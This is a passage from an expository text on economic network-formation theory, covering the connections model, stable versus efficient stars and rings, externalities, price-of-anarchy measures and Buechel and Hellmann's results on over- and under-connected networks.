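The gains of i and j are measured after subtracting c from each. Everyone else's gains are the externality, the link's effect on people other than i and j. These gains are never negative in the connections model, as the efficiency proof showed. The group is better off with the link whenever the sum of everyone's gains is positive, but i and j consider only their own gains, and either can refuse the link.

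### Adding one more leaf

Suppose a star already has m players and a newcomer links to its centre.

- The centre gains δ − c.
- The newcomer gains δ + (m − 1)δ² − c, because the centre leads to m − 1 other people.
- The m − 1 existing leaves gain δ² each, or (m − 1)δ² together.

The total payoff rises by 2δ − 2c + 2(m − 1)δ², which equals 0.5(m − 1) − 0.2 when δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6.

| Players already in the star | Centre's gain | Newcomer's gain | Other leaves' gains | Change in total | Total of the new star |
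|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 99 | −0.1 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 48.8 | 2,405.7 |

The centre loses 0.1 on every link, however large the star is. When the hundredth member joins, the total benefits to all members rise by 50, before costs. The centre gets 0.5 of that 50, or 1 percent, but pays half the cost of the link.

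Jackson notes, citing Ronald Burt, that sociologists would expect somebody in such a central position to do well. The connections model gives the opposite result because people in it benefit from whom they can reach and get nothing for passing things on.

When c is between δ − δ² and δ, the existing leaves of a star gain from a newcomer just as they do at higher costs, but the centre gains too, so the externality does not prevent the link. A link between two leaves has no externality, because it changes nobody else's distances. The two leaves receive the link's entire value, so their decision is also the right one for the group.

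The ring of five is an intermediate case. With δ = 0.5, each link is worth 0.5625 to each of the two players it joins. It also gives two other players a shorter route, which is worth 0.125 to each. The total benefit is 1.375. Because the two linked players each pay c, the group should keep the link as long as c is below half of that total, or 0.6875, but either of the two gains by cutting it once c exceeds 0.5625.

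Firms that share research face a similar problem. König, Battiston and Schweitzer (2008), in *Modeling Evolving Innovation Networks*, review the connections model as a starting point for studying such firms. They note that a firm often earns far less from new knowledge than it invested, because others use the knowledge without paying for it, and that this weakens the incentive to do research. In the connections model, the firm at the centre may not have produced any knowledge itself, but it gives other firms access to one another without being compensated.

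### Three obstacles to building a star

When c is above δ, three different things can stop a group from building an efficient star.

One reason private and social returns differ is that the leaf does not pay the centre. When a fifth player joins a star of four with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the newcomer gains 0.65 and the centre loses 0.1. Together they would gain 0.55, but the centre refuses the link. Both the gain and the loss fall on the two ends of the link, so the problem is how they divide its value rather than an externality in the strict sense.

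For the last leaf of a star with n players, the joint gain of the two ends is

2δ + (n − 2)δ² − 2c

This is positive whenever c is below δ + ((n − 2)/2)δ², which is also the highest link cost at which the star is efficient. So in a complete, efficient star, each leaf gains more from its link than the centre loses by keeping it. If the star is unstable, it is only because the leaves cannot transfer part of their gains to the centre.

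In a small star, a link that would help the group can also fail to form because other players benefit from it without sharing its cost. Suppose δ is 0.5, c is 0.7 and a third player joins a linked pair. The centre loses 0.2 and the newcomer gains 0.05, so together they lose 0.15 and would turn down the link even if they pooled their payoffs. But the other leaf gains 0.25, which leaves the group 0.1 better off. When a fourth player joins, the newcomer gains 0.3, which more than covers the centre's loss of 0.2. In general, adding a leaf to a star of m players benefits the group but leaves the two ends of the new link jointly worse off when c is between δ + ((m − 1)/2)δ² and δ + (m − 1)δ².

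The remaining obstacle is that the first link leaves both players worse off. At c = 0.6, two linked players have a total payoff of −0.2, while a star of three has a total payoff of 0.1. Jackson points out that people can get stuck at the empty network because any single link lowers the total, even though larger networks are valuable. Even people who cared only about the group's total would not form the first link if they judged links one at a time.

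A star of m players has a positive total only if

m > 2 + 2(c − δ)/δ²

With δ = 0.5, a star needs three players to have a positive total value at c = 0.6, 15 at c = 2 and 95 at c = 12. If a group of 100 built its star one leaf at a time at c = 12, its total value would fall to −540.5 when the star had 47 players. The total would become positive only when the 95th player joined, and it would end at 148.5. The group would therefore have to commit to nearly the whole star before forming any of it.

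### The range of costs where the star is efficient but unstable

People will not keep an efficient star when c is between δ and δ + ((n − 2)/2)δ². The range for three decay factors is as follows.

| Decay factor δ | Group of 5 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.115 | 0.1 to 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.875 | 0.5 to 12.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 2.115 | 0.9 to 40.59 |

The range is ((n − 2)/2)δ² wide, so doubling δ makes it four times as wide. It also widens as the group grows, because a larger group makes a link to the centre worth more to each leaf but no more to the centre.

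The star is efficient over a range of costs that starts at δ − δ² and has a width of nδ²/2. It is unstable over a share of 1 − 2/n of that range, whatever the decay factor. This share is one third for three players, 60 percent for five and 98 percent for 100, so in a large group people would maintain an efficient star over only a small part of the range.

The loss from a missing star is largest at the bottom of the cost range, where the centre's own loss would be smallest. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.51, the centre of a star of 100 has a payoff of −0.99, while the star as a whole is worth about 2,423.5. As c rises, the centre's losses grow and the star's total value shrinks, reaching zero at c = 12.75.

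### The same gap at a fixed link cost

A group usually has more influence over how well news travels than over what a friendship costs, so it is also useful to fix c and vary δ. At c = 0.6, the star becomes efficient when δ satisfies

δ + ((n − 2)/2)δ² = 0.6

The solution is about 0.38 for five players, 0.10 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. If δ is below this value, links cost the group more than they return, so the empty network is both efficient and stable. If δ is above 0.6, the centre gains from each link, and the star is both efficient and stable. The gap lies between the solution and 0.6, so it widens as the group grows.

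This is consistent with the previous table, in which slower decay made the problem worse. Slower decay raises both ends of the range of costs, the upper end faster, so the range widens but a fixed cost such as 0.6 can end up below it. This can happen only if c is less than 1, because a direct contact is never worth more than 1. If a link costs 1.2, the centre of a star loses on each link at every decay factor, and for five players the gap runs from a decay factor of about 0.62 to 1.

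Better information flow can also increase the loss before eliminating it. For five players and c = 0.6, the star's total is 0.32 at δ = 0.4, 2.2 at δ = 0.5 and 3.23 at δ = 0.55. Only the empty network is stable in all three cases, so the group gets none of this value. From about δ = 0.56 the ring is also stable, and at δ = 0.58 a group that managed to form it would get 3.16 out of a possible 3.88.

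### Very fast and very slow decay

When decay is very fast, friends of friends are worth almost nothing, so the externality is very small. With δ = 0.01, the star of five players is efficient but unstable only for costs between 0.01 and 0.01015. A large enough group can offset this because many tiny benefits add up. With 10,000 players and the same δ, the upper end of the range is about 0.51, more than 50 times the value of a direct contact.

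When decay is very slow, each person a player can reach is worth nearly 1, however far away. The star is then worth only slightly more than other networks that connect everybody with n − 1 links. For example, with five players, δ = 0.99 and c = 0.8, the star is worth 13.28 and the line 13.20.

When decay is slow, the value of a link depends mainly on whether it is the only route to somebody. In a ring, players can reach everybody the other way round at little loss, so they have little reason to keep any particular link. With δ = 0.99, a player in a ring of five gains by cutting a link as soon as c is above about 0.04. As δ approaches 1, this incentive to cut links rules out every network with a loop. A network without loops has players with only one link, and the neighbour of such a player keeps that link only if c is below δ.

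The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether a link costs more or less than 1. If it costs less, people will keep any network that connects everyone without loops, and all such networks are nearly efficient. If it costs more, they keep no links, even though a star would benefit the group as a whole up to a cost of about n/2. In a group of 100, this happens at costs between 1 and about 50.

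### How costly links can be before nothing is stable

Above δ, the star is out of the question, but other networks may survive for a while. In a ring of 2m + 1 players, each player has two others at every distance from 1 to m. A player who cuts a link ends up at the end of a line, with one other player at every distance from 1 to 2m. The benefits lost are

2(δ + δ² + … + δ^m) − (δ + δ² + … + δ^(2m))

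The terms up to δ^m partly cancel, which leaves

(δ + … + δ^m) − (δ^(m+1) + … + δ^(2m)) = (1 − δ^m)(δ + … + δ^m)

The remaining sum equals δ(1 − δ^m)/(1 − δ), so nobody cuts a link as long as c is no higher than

δ(1 − δ^m)²/(1 − δ)

For m = 2 and δ = 0.5, this is 0.5625, the figure for the ring of five. As the ring gets longer, the limit approaches δ/(1 − δ), which is 1 when δ = 0.5.

Longer rings may also be unstable because players on opposite sides may want a shortcut. In a ring of seven with δ = 0.5, a link to one of the two most distant players brings that player from three steps away to one and the other from three steps to two. Each end of the new link gains 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5, so both want it if c is below 0.5. A ring is stable only if c is low enough that no player wants to cut a link and high enough that no two players want to add a shortcut.

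| Players in the ring (δ = 0.5) | Shortcuts pay if c is below | Cuts pay if c is above | Star of the same size is efficient up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.875 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.766 | 1.125 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.879 | 1.375 |
| 11 | 0.9375 | 0.9385 | 1.625 |
| 13 | 1.094 | 0.969 | 1.875 |

With this decay factor, a ring of 11 players is stable only in a tiny range of link costs, and larger rings are never stable. In a ring of 13, for example, at every cost either a player wants to cut a link or two players want to add one.

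However, a small ring can survive inside a large group. Suppose 100 people have δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, and seven of them have formed a ring while the other 93 have no links. Anyone in the ring who linked to an outsider would gain 0.5 and bear a cost of 0.6, so no one in the ring would accept the link. Two outsiders would also lose by linking to each other. This network is stable, with a total payoff of 3.85, compared with 2,405.7 for the star.

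Larger groups can also support denser networks than rings. In the Hoffman–Singleton graph, a network of 50 players, everyone has seven links and reaches the other 42 players in exactly two steps, each by only one route. With δ = 0.5, a player who cuts a link loses 0.4375 + 6 × 0.125 = 1.1875, because that neighbour moves from one step away to four and the neighbour's six other contacts move from two steps to three. Adding a link would bring a player only 0.25. The network is therefore stable at costs well above the limit for any ring.

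There is also a simple upper limit that applies to every network. Nobody in a stable network can have a negative payoff, as the result of Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç implies. A player with d links has d direct contacts, and the other n − 1 − d players are at least two steps away. For the player to break even,

d·c ≤ d·δ + (n − 1 − d)δ²

or, dividing by d,

c ≤ δ + ((n − 1 − d)/d)δ²

When c is above δ, everyone with links has at least two. The right-hand side is highest when d is 2, so no network with links is stable once c exceeds

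δ + ((n − 3)/2)δ²

This is δ²/2 below the cost at which the star stops being efficient. So for any decay factor and group size, there is a range of costs in which the star has a positive total value but only the empty network is stable.

The true range is much wider, because the limit is based on a player who reaches everyone within two steps through just two contacts. Those contacts would need many links of their own, and they must break even too. The same inequality with d = 3 shows that any player with three or more links has a negative payoff when c is above δ + ((n − 4)/3)δ². Everyone with links then has exactly two, so the network is a ring, and a ring cannot be stable once c reaches δ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.5, this extra step lowers the limit from 12.625 to 8.5 for 100 players, and from 0.75 to about 0.583 for five players, where the exact figure is 0.5625.

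### Two ratios for measuring the loss

Computer scientists measure this loss with two ratios. The price of anarchy compares the efficient network with the worst stable one, and the price of stability compares it with the best stable one. Here each ratio divides the efficient network's total payoff by the stable network's, so 1 means no loss and higher numbers mean greater loss. The price of stability is useful when someone can propose a network but cannot force anyone to stay in it.

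The results for five players with δ = 0.5 are as follows.

| Link cost c | Efficient total | Worst stable total | Best stable total | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.0 | unbounded | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded |

When c is above δ, the empty network is stable and has a total of zero. If the star is efficient, the price of anarchy divides a positive number by zero, so it is unbounded. The price of stability is still finite if another stable network has a positive total, as the ring does at c = 0.55. If the empty network is the only stable one, the price of stability is unbounded too. When c is above 0.875, the empty network is also efficient, so there is no loss to measure.

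If a group ends up with no links when the star is efficient, it loses the star's whole total. The ratio is unbounded in every such case, however small the loss, so it is better to give the loss as well. For a group of five with δ = 0.5, the loss is 0.04 at c = 0.87 and 2.2 at c = 0.6. The loss grows roughly with the square of the group's size. At c = 0.6, it is 0.44 per person in a group of five and about 24 per person in a group of 100.

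The price of anarchy can also be much higher than the price of stability. In the group of 100 at c = 0.6, the empty network makes the price of anarchy unbounded. But 50 of the players could form the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which nobody would leave and no outsider could join. Its total payoff is 490, so the price of stability is at most 4.9, and lower if a better stable network exists.

The ratio also depends on the baseline from which payoffs are measured. Kliemann (2013), in *The Price of Anarchy in Bilateral Network Formation in an Adversary Model*, defines it as the highest total cost in any equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. One could define it similarly in the connections model by treating cost as the shortfall from an ideal in which everyone has a free direct link to everyone else. For five players with δ = 0.5, the ideal is worth 10. At c = 0.6, the star falls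 short of it by 7.8 and the empty network by 10, so the ratio is only 1.28, although the networks and people's choices are unchanged. In a group of 100 the ratio would be 1.95, even though the group loses more than 2,400 by having no links instead of a star.

### What researchers have proved about the ratios

The price of anarchy is 1 when c is below δ − δ², because the complete network is then both efficient and the only stable network. Baumann and Stiller (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy of a Network Creation Game with Exponential Payoff*, studied the price of anarchy above that cost and reduced the problem to finding the largest number of links a stable network can have.

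This works for costs between δ − δ² and δ − δ³ because two players three or more steps apart would each gain at least δ − δ³ from a link, which is more than it costs. Everyone in a stable network is therefore within two steps of everyone else. The calculation in the efficiency proof shows that the total payoff of such a network depends only on its number of links and falls with each extra one, so the worst stable network is the one with the most links.

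Such a network can have far more links than the star. Suppose 100 people split into two groups of 50, and everyone links to everyone in the other group. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.37, nobody cuts a link, because moving a contact from one step away to three loses 0.375 in benefits and saves only 0.37. Nobody adds a link inside their own group either, because that would bring only 0.25. The network has 2,500 links and a total payoff of 1,875. The star has 99 links and a total payoff of about 2,451, which is 1.31 times as much.

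Baumann and Stiller gave an exact expression for the price of anarchy in this range. According to *The Price of Anarchy for Network Formation in an Adversary Model* (2012), it is never more than 4/(1 + 2δ). With δ = 0.5 this bound is 2, so even the worst stable network has at least half the efficient total. The bound approaches 4 as δ nears 0 (fast decay) and 4/3 as δ nears 1 (slow decay). Unlike the result for link costs above δ, it does not depend on group size.

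The same 2012 paper describes the range above δ − δ³ as not fully understood. Part of this range is easy to settle if the loss is measured in payoffs, because the price of anarchy is unbounded wherever c is above δ and the star is efficient. Between δ − δ³ and δ, the star is stable, so the price of stability is 1. The price of anarchy is harder to find in this range because players can be three or more steps apart, so the total payoff no longer depends only on the number of links. With five players and δ = 0.5, the worst stable network in this range is the star with a tail, and the price of anarchy at c = 0.4 is only 1.15.

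Computer scientists have done more work on a related game in which people pay for links and want to minimise the sum of their distances to everyone else. Jacomo Corbo and David Parkes introduced the version that requires mutual consent in 2005. Anyone who cannot reach everybody has infinite costs, so every stable network connects everyone, which rules out the empty network. Stable networks can still cost many times more than the best one, and the price of anarchy measures how large that ratio can get. If there are n people and a link costs each end α, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the smaller of √α and n/√α. It is highest when α is about n, where it is of the order of √n.

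*The Impact of Cooperation in Bilateral Network Creation* (2022) describes this version as still widely unexplored and attributes much of the difficulty to how little cooperation pairwise stability allows. This limit partly explains why a star is hard to build in the connections model, since two players deciding on a single link cannot agree on what the rest of the group will do.

The losses can be much smaller if the person in the middle receives the benefit of connecting others. *Topologies and Price of Stability of Complex Strategic Networks with Localized Payoffs* (Vallam, Subramanian and colleagues, 2012) studies a model in which the intermediary receives all of this benefit. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the centre of a star of five has a payoff of 0.6 in this model, compared with −0.4 in the connections model. The best stable network is efficient for almost all values of δ and c, and has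 at least half the efficient total for the rest. The comparison is not exact, because people in this model gain from indirect connections only when they are the intermediary. The efficient network is also often two equal groups with every possible link between them, so no single centre bears the costs for everyone.

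## What it means for a network to be under-connected

Jackson and Wolinsky describe every stable network that has links when c is above δ as "over-connected from an efficiency perspective". Every player with links in such a network has at least two, so m connected players have at least m links, while a star would connect them with m − 1. But Buechel and Hellmann proved that removing any set of links from a stable network in the connections model cannot raise its total payoff.

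The two statements are compatible because they make different comparisons. Jackson and Wolinsky compare a stable network with the best network that anyone could draw. Buechel and Hellmann compare it only with networks that differ in one direction, and they define two terms:

- A network is over-connected if removing some of its links, and adding none, would raise welfare.
- A network is under-connected if adding some links, and removing none, would raise welfare.

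Jackson and Wolinsky's comparison suits a planner who can redesign the whole network, like an airline choosing its routes. A government usually has less control over who deals with whom, but it can make links cheaper with a subsidy or more expensive with a tax. It needs to know whether to encourage or discourage links, and Buechel and Hellmann's definitions address that question.

A network can fit both definitions at once. Suppose two of five players are linked to each other and the others have no links, with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6. The total payoff is −0.2. Removing the link would raise it to zero, and adding three more links to make a star would raise it to 2.2.

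If a network leaves people out, counting links can also give the opposite answer to Jackson and Wolinsky's. The stable ring of seven in a group of 100 has seven links, which is one more than a star of the same seven players but 92 fewer than the efficient star of all 100.

### Why removing links never helps

Buechel and Hellmann's first theorem covers any model with positive externalities, meaning that a new link never harms any player other than the two it connects. In such a model, a network is not over-connected if no player can gain by cutting any set of their own links.

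To prove it, we can remove any set of links from such a network in two steps and track the effect on one player, A. We first remove the links in the set that belong to A. A does not gain, because otherwise A would already have cut them. We then remove the rest, which connect other people. A does not gain from this either, because externalities are positive. The same argument applies to every player, so nobody is better off after the removal.

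Every player likes the stable network at least as much as any network formed by removing links from it, so the theorem holds for any measure of welfare that respects unanimous preferences, not only total payoff. If the complete network is stable, it is therefore also efficient, because every other network is the complete network with some links removed.

Pairwise stability considers cuts one link at a time, while the proof requires that no player gain by cutting several links together. A network can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose a trader needs both a supplier and a customer, and each link costs the trader 1. Together the links bring in 1.5, but either one alone brings in nothing. The trader loses 0.5 with both links, 1 with only one, and nothing with neither, so the trader gains by cutting both but not by cutting just one. If the supplier and the customer are indifferent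 to the links, this network is pairwise stable and over-connected.

Buechel and Hellmann rule out such cases by assuming concavity, which means that a link is worth no more to a player who has additional links than to one who does not. The trader's payoff is not concave, because the second link is worth more than the first.

The connections model satisfies it because only the shortest path counts. The more links A has, the harder it is for a new one to shorten A's best route to anyone. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç's result about cutting several links at once relies on this property. They proved it for identical players, and Buechel and Hellmann extended the proof to players with different values and costs.

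The theorem applies even to very dense networks. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.37, the stable network that links everyone in one group of 50 to everyone in another has 2,500 links and a total payoff of 1,875. If a planner keeps only the links of one person in each group, 99 links remain and the total falls to about 1,851. Removing each of the other 2,401 links saves 0.74 in costs but moves two people from one step apart to three, which reduces their combined benefits by 0.75. A star also has 99 links and produces a higher total than either network, but the planner can reach it only by adding links within a group as well as removing links between the groups.

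### The tetrahedron

Jackson and Wolinsky's example of an over-connected network is also under-connected by the later definition. Its 16 players form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four corners and six edges. One player sits at each corner and two more sit along each edge, so each edge is a chain of three links. The network has 18 links in total, compared with 15 in a star with 16 players.

With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the tetrahedron has a total payoff of about 140.4 and the star about 167.1. The star is not stable because c is greater than δ, but the tetrahedron is stable because its detours are long. If a corner player cuts a link, the neighbour at the other end moves from one step away to eight, and several other players also move further away. The corner player would lose about 1.13 in benefits and save only 1 in link costs. The other players would lose even more benefits by cutting a link.

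Nobody adds a link either. The most attractive missing links would connect players on opposite edges, who are five steps apart. Such a link would bring each of the two about 0.829 in benefits, less than its cost of 1. It would also shorten routes for eight other players.

| Effect of adding one link between opposite edges | Change in payoffs |
|---|---|
| Benefits to its two ends | +1.657 |
| Benefits to eight other players | +1.607 |
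| Cost to its two ends | −2.000 |
| Change in the total | +1.264 |

The two ends would each lose 0.171 by forming the link, so they refuse it even though it would make the group better off. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.171 to each would be enough to get them to form it. This would cost about 0.34 in total and benefit everyone else by 1.607.

With a decay factor of δ = 0.9, the tetrahedron is stable for link costs between about 0.829 and 1.130. The extra link would raise the total at any cost below about 1.632, so the tetrahedron is under-connected whenever it is stable. Buechel and Hellmann show that this is true at every decay factor.

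However, subsidies for new links cannot turn the tetrahedron into the star. By the upper bound in the efficiency proof, no network with 19 or more links has a total above 160 at these values. To exceed 160, the group would have to remove some of the tetrahedron's links as well as add new ones.

### Stable networks with the wrong shape

The ring of five is stable at c = 0.55, with δ = 0.5, but its total of 2.0 is below the star's 2.6. By the theorem, it is not over-connected. It is not under-connected either, because all its players are already within two steps of one another, so an extra link helps only its two ends, who together gain 0.5 at a cost of 1.1. To turn the ring into a star, a planner would have to remove three links and add two. A general tax on links would address only the removals, and a general subsidy only the additions.

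By the same reasoning, if c is above δ − δ², adding links to any network in which everybody is within two steps of everybody else lowers the total. The network of two groups of 50 is therefore neither over-connected nor under-connected, despite its 2,500 links.

Larger rings leave people further apart, so a shortcut can help people other than the two it links. Even so, a ring of seven can be stable without being under-connected, although Buechel and Hellmann's 2009 working paper stated that rings of seven or more are under-connected at every cost at which they are stable. With δ = 0.5, a ring of seven is stable for costs between 0.5 and about 0.766. A single shortcut brings its two ends 0.5 each and two other players 0.125 each, for a total of 1.25. It costs the group 2c, so it is worth adding only if c is below 0.625. Two well-placed shortcuts bring 2.5, which gives the same limit, and further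 ones bring less per link. Between 0.625 and 0.766, the ring of seven is therefore not under-connected but has the wrong shape, like the ring of five.

| Stable network (δ = 0.5) | Total | Best total after adding links only | Total of the star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of five, c = 0.55 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Ring of seven, c = 0.55 | 4.55 | 4.85 | 6.9 |
| Ring of seven, c = 0.7 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 5.1 |
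| Five players with no links, c = 0.55 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The empty network is under-connected whenever the star has a positive total, because adding links to the empty network can produce the star. A single subsidised link improves the tetrahedron, but when c is above δ, a planner has to add at least two links to the empty network before the total rises above zero.

Whether a network is under-connected can also depend on how welfare is measured, whereas the result that it is not over-connected does not. With five players and c = 0.8, the empty network has too few links if welfare is total payoff, but it is Pareto efficient, so a planner who put the worst-off player first would add no links.

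### When links harm other people

In other models, people form too many links. Jackson and Wolinsky's 1996 article includes one about researchers who write papers together. Each researcher has one unit of time and divides it equally among their projects. If i has nᵢ projects and j has nⱼ, their joint project brings each of them

1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ + 1/(nᵢnⱼ)

The first two terms are the time that i and j put in. The last is a synergy, which is greatest when both concentrate on this project. A researcher with no projects gets zero. As Jackson points out, links have no direct cost in this model, but a new project reduces the synergy in existing ones.

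With four researchers, the best arrangement is two separate pairs, A with B and C with D. Each researcher gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, for a total of 12. But A and C would both gain by starting a project together. A's work with B would then bring A only 2, but the new project would add 1.25, so A's payoff would rise from 3 to 3.25. B and D, who have no say in this, would each drop from 3 to 2.

The process continues until everyone is working with everyone else.

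| Project added | The two who add it | The other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pairs AB and CD) | – | – | 12 |
| A with C | 3 → 3.25 | 3 → 2 | 10.5 |
| B with D | 2 → 2.5 | 3.25 → 2.5 | 10 |
| A with D | 2.5 → 2.78 | 2.5 → 2 | 9.56 |
| B with C | 2 → 2.33 | 2.78 → 2.33 | 9.33 |

Each new project benefits the two people who start it, but in the complete network, which is the only stable one, all four people get 2.33 instead of 3. The five players who dismantle their ring in the connections model also end up worse off through individually profitable steps, but those steps remove links.

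In larger groups, stable networks consist of separate teams of very different sizes, and everyone in a team has a project with every other member. For example, a pair can stay separate from a team of four. If one of the pair started a project with someone in the team, their payoff would fall from 3 to about 2.88, because the new partner would be dividing their time among four projects. Buechel and Hellmann prove in the working paper that with three or more researchers, every stable network is over-connected. Any team of three or more would have a higher total payoff if its members dropped projects until they were working in separate pairs, with one line of three if the number of members is odd.

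Even job news, the usual example for the connections model, can lead people to form too many connections. In the hiring model of *Equilibria, Efficiency, and Inequality in Network Formation for Hiring and Opportunity* (2024), people pass opportunities to their contacts, but extra connections send more of these opportunities to people who do not need them. When forming connections is frictionless, a person's second connection harms others more than it benefits the two people who form it. Pairing people off is almost as good as the best possible network, and efficient networks are better for everybody than the ones people form. Whether job seekers have too few or too many contacts therefore depends on whether many people can use the news or it is about an opening that only one can take.

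### Why the second theorem needs more conditions

A stable network can be under-connected even if links never benefit outsiders, because a link needs both players' consent. The mirror image of the first theorem therefore does not hold in general. Suppose a link would raise one player's payoff by 5, lower the other's by 1 and lower everyone else's by 1 in total. The second player refuses the link, although it would raise the total payoff by 3.

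Buechel and Hellmann's second theorem therefore uses a different test of stability. A network is pairwise stable with transfers if no linked pair would gain jointly by cutting their link and no unlinked pair would gain jointly by adding one. If externalities are negative and payoffs are concave, no network that passes this test is under-connected, as measured by total payoff.

The proof begins by adding any set of links to such a network. Other players' links can only harm a player, so each player does no better than if only their own new links had formed. By concavity, those links together bring the player no more than the sum of what each would bring alone. Adding this up over all players counts each new link once for each of the two players it connects, which gives their joint gain from the link. That gain cannot be positive, or they would already have formed the link, so the total payoff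 does not rise.

Sanjeev Goyal and Sumit Joshi's model of patent races meets these conditions. Firms form research partnerships that speed up both partners' work and lower every other firm's chance of finishing first. Payoffs are concave, and the firms' total payoff depends only on the number of partnerships. By the theorem, any network that is pairwise stable with transfers has at least as many partnerships as would maximize the firms' total payoff.

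The theorem does not cover the co-author model, because that model's payoffs are not concave. Suppose A's only project is with B, who has no other projects. Adding a project with C, who has one other, would raise A's payoff by 0.25. If A already had a second project, with someone who has ten, adding the same project with C would raise A's payoff by about 0.48. The gain is larger because A's time is already split, so another project dilutes it less.

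The working paper by Buechel and Hellmann also discusses Goyal and Joshi's model of free-trade agreements, in which a stable network can have too few links despite negative externalities. A country's payoff is the benefit to its consumers plus the profits of its one firm, which can sell abroad only under an agreement. Suppose nine of ten countries have agreements with one another and the tenth has none. The tenth country's payoff is 0.375, in units that depend on market size. A single agreement would lower this to about 0.342, because its firm would lose its home monopoly and gain access to only one crowded market. Agreements with all nine would raise it to about 0.496, and the other nine countries would gain slightly too. But the tenth country refuses the first agreement. Its partner would gain about 0.118, more than enough to cover the tenth country's loss of 0.033, so the tenth country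 refuses only because the model has no payments between countries.

### Firms that share ideas and compete

Many real links help some outsiders and harm others. *A Degree‐Distance‐Based Connections Model with Negative and Positive Externalities* combines the connections and co-author models, so that people gain from indirect contacts but lose when those contacts are busy with others. The combined model has new stable networks, such as a star with links between some of its leaves, and some networks that leave people disconnected can be efficient. Neither of Buechel and Hellmann's theorems applies when both effects are present, and whether a stable network has too few or too many links depends on which effect is stronger.

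*Innovation and Strategic Network Formation* (Dasaratha, 2023) studies under-connection among a large number of innovating firms. Each firm may discover one idea, and a product combines several ideas. A firm earns a monopoly profit from a product that includes its own idea if no other firm knows all the ideas involved, and otherwise earns nothing from it. Each firm chooses how open to be, for instance by locating near other firms or sending employees to conferences, but does not choose particular partners. The chance that one firm learns from another is the first firm's openness multiplied by the second's. A firm that learns from another also learns, with some probability, everything the other has learned from third parties.

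Links in this model have no fixed cost. The disadvantage of openness is that a firm's ideas may leak to a competitor. Contact between two firms can give a third access to new ideas, but it can also create a rival that knows the same ideas as the third firm.

How far ideas spread depends on how many firms an average firm learns second-hand ideas from. Ideas stay within small clusters if that number is below one, but spread through a large, connected share of the industry if it is above one. Dasaratha proves that in equilibrium it approaches one as the number of firms grows.

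Below one, a firm gains from being more open, because it can combine ideas from separate sources that nobody else has brought together. Above one, one contact in the large connected group gives a firm access to most of what the group knows, so a second contact adds little. The firm also has more to lose from a leak, so it becomes more secretive.

At this threshold, firms discover only a vanishing share of the possible products, but slightly more openness would change that. If each contact passed on everything it had learned, and the average firm learned from 1.1 others instead of one, about 18 percent of firms would each learn about 18 percent of all ideas discovered, according to a standard formula for large random networks.

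The positive externality is stronger at the equilibrium because most of a firm's rivals learn its ideas through the firm itself. Contact between two other firms therefore adds little competition but can spread many ideas. In an earlier version of the paper, Dasaratha (2019) found that even without counting consumers, average profits would be much higher if firms were more open. In that version, the reverse holds if firms learn only each other's own ideas, with no indirect learning. Contact between two firms can then only harm a third, so less openness would raise average profits.

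The result also depends on how harsh competition is. If a firm still earns something when a rival knows the same ideas, perhaps because it reached the market first, firms are more open and the equilibrium is above the threshold. It is then unclear whether more openness would help. If competition causes losses, the equilibrium is below the threshold. Dasaratha relates the model to AnnaLee Saxenian's study of the technology firms in Silicon Valley and on Route 128, near Boston. She found that Silicon Valley's firms were more open and grew faster. That fits the model, but the regions also differed in other ways that could explain the faster growth.

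A network that is known to be too sparse can still be hard to fix. In Dasaratha's model, a broad subsidy for interaction has little effect because firms respond by becoming more secretive, and at the equilibrium a subsidy for research has little effect on the share of possible products that firms discover. Adding participants who have no reason to keep secrets, such as academics or open-source developers, does work. If they make up any fixed share of the industry, a large connected group forms around them. They help by passing on other people's ideas, so they need none of their own. The centre of a star provides the same service in the connections model, but at a private loss whenever c is above δ.

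## Who may form a link, in what order, and with how much foresight

The centre of a star loses from each link when c is above δ because it pays half the link's cost. If the leaves paid the whole cost, the centre would have no reason to refuse them. In Bala and Goyal's 2000 model, a player can form a link to anyone without their consent and pays its full cost. In the version closest to Jackson and Wolinsky's, both ends benefit from the link, and benefits decay with distance in the same way.

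### When one player pays for the whole link

To compare the two rules fairly, let k be the total cost of a link. Under Jackson and Wolinsky's rule, the two linked players each pay c, so k = 2c. The best network for the group depends on k but not on who pays it, so the efficiency theorem still applies. The star is efficient when k is between 2(δ − δ²) and 2δ + (n − 2)δ². With δ = 0.5 and 100 players, this range is 0.5 to 25.5.

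Bala and Goyal looked for strict Nash equilibria, in which every player would do worse with any other choice of links. Olaizola and Valenciano (2015), in *A Unifying Model of Strategic Network Formation*, set out their results next to Jackson and Wolinsky's:

- If k < δ − δ², only the complete network is an equilibrium.
- If δ − δ² < k < δ, a star is an equilibrium whoever pays for its links.
- If δ < k < δ + (n − 2)δ², a star is an equilibrium only if the leaves pay for all its links.
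- If k > δ, the empty network is an equilibrium too.

The upper limit in the third result is the total benefit a leaf gets from its one link, δ from the centre plus δ² from each of the other n − 2 leaves. With δ = 0.5 and 100 players, this limit is 25. With these values, the two rules compare as follows.

| Total cost of a link, k | Best network | Each end pays half | One end pays everything |
|---|---|---|---|
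| Below 0.25 | Complete | Complete network lasts | Complete network lasts |
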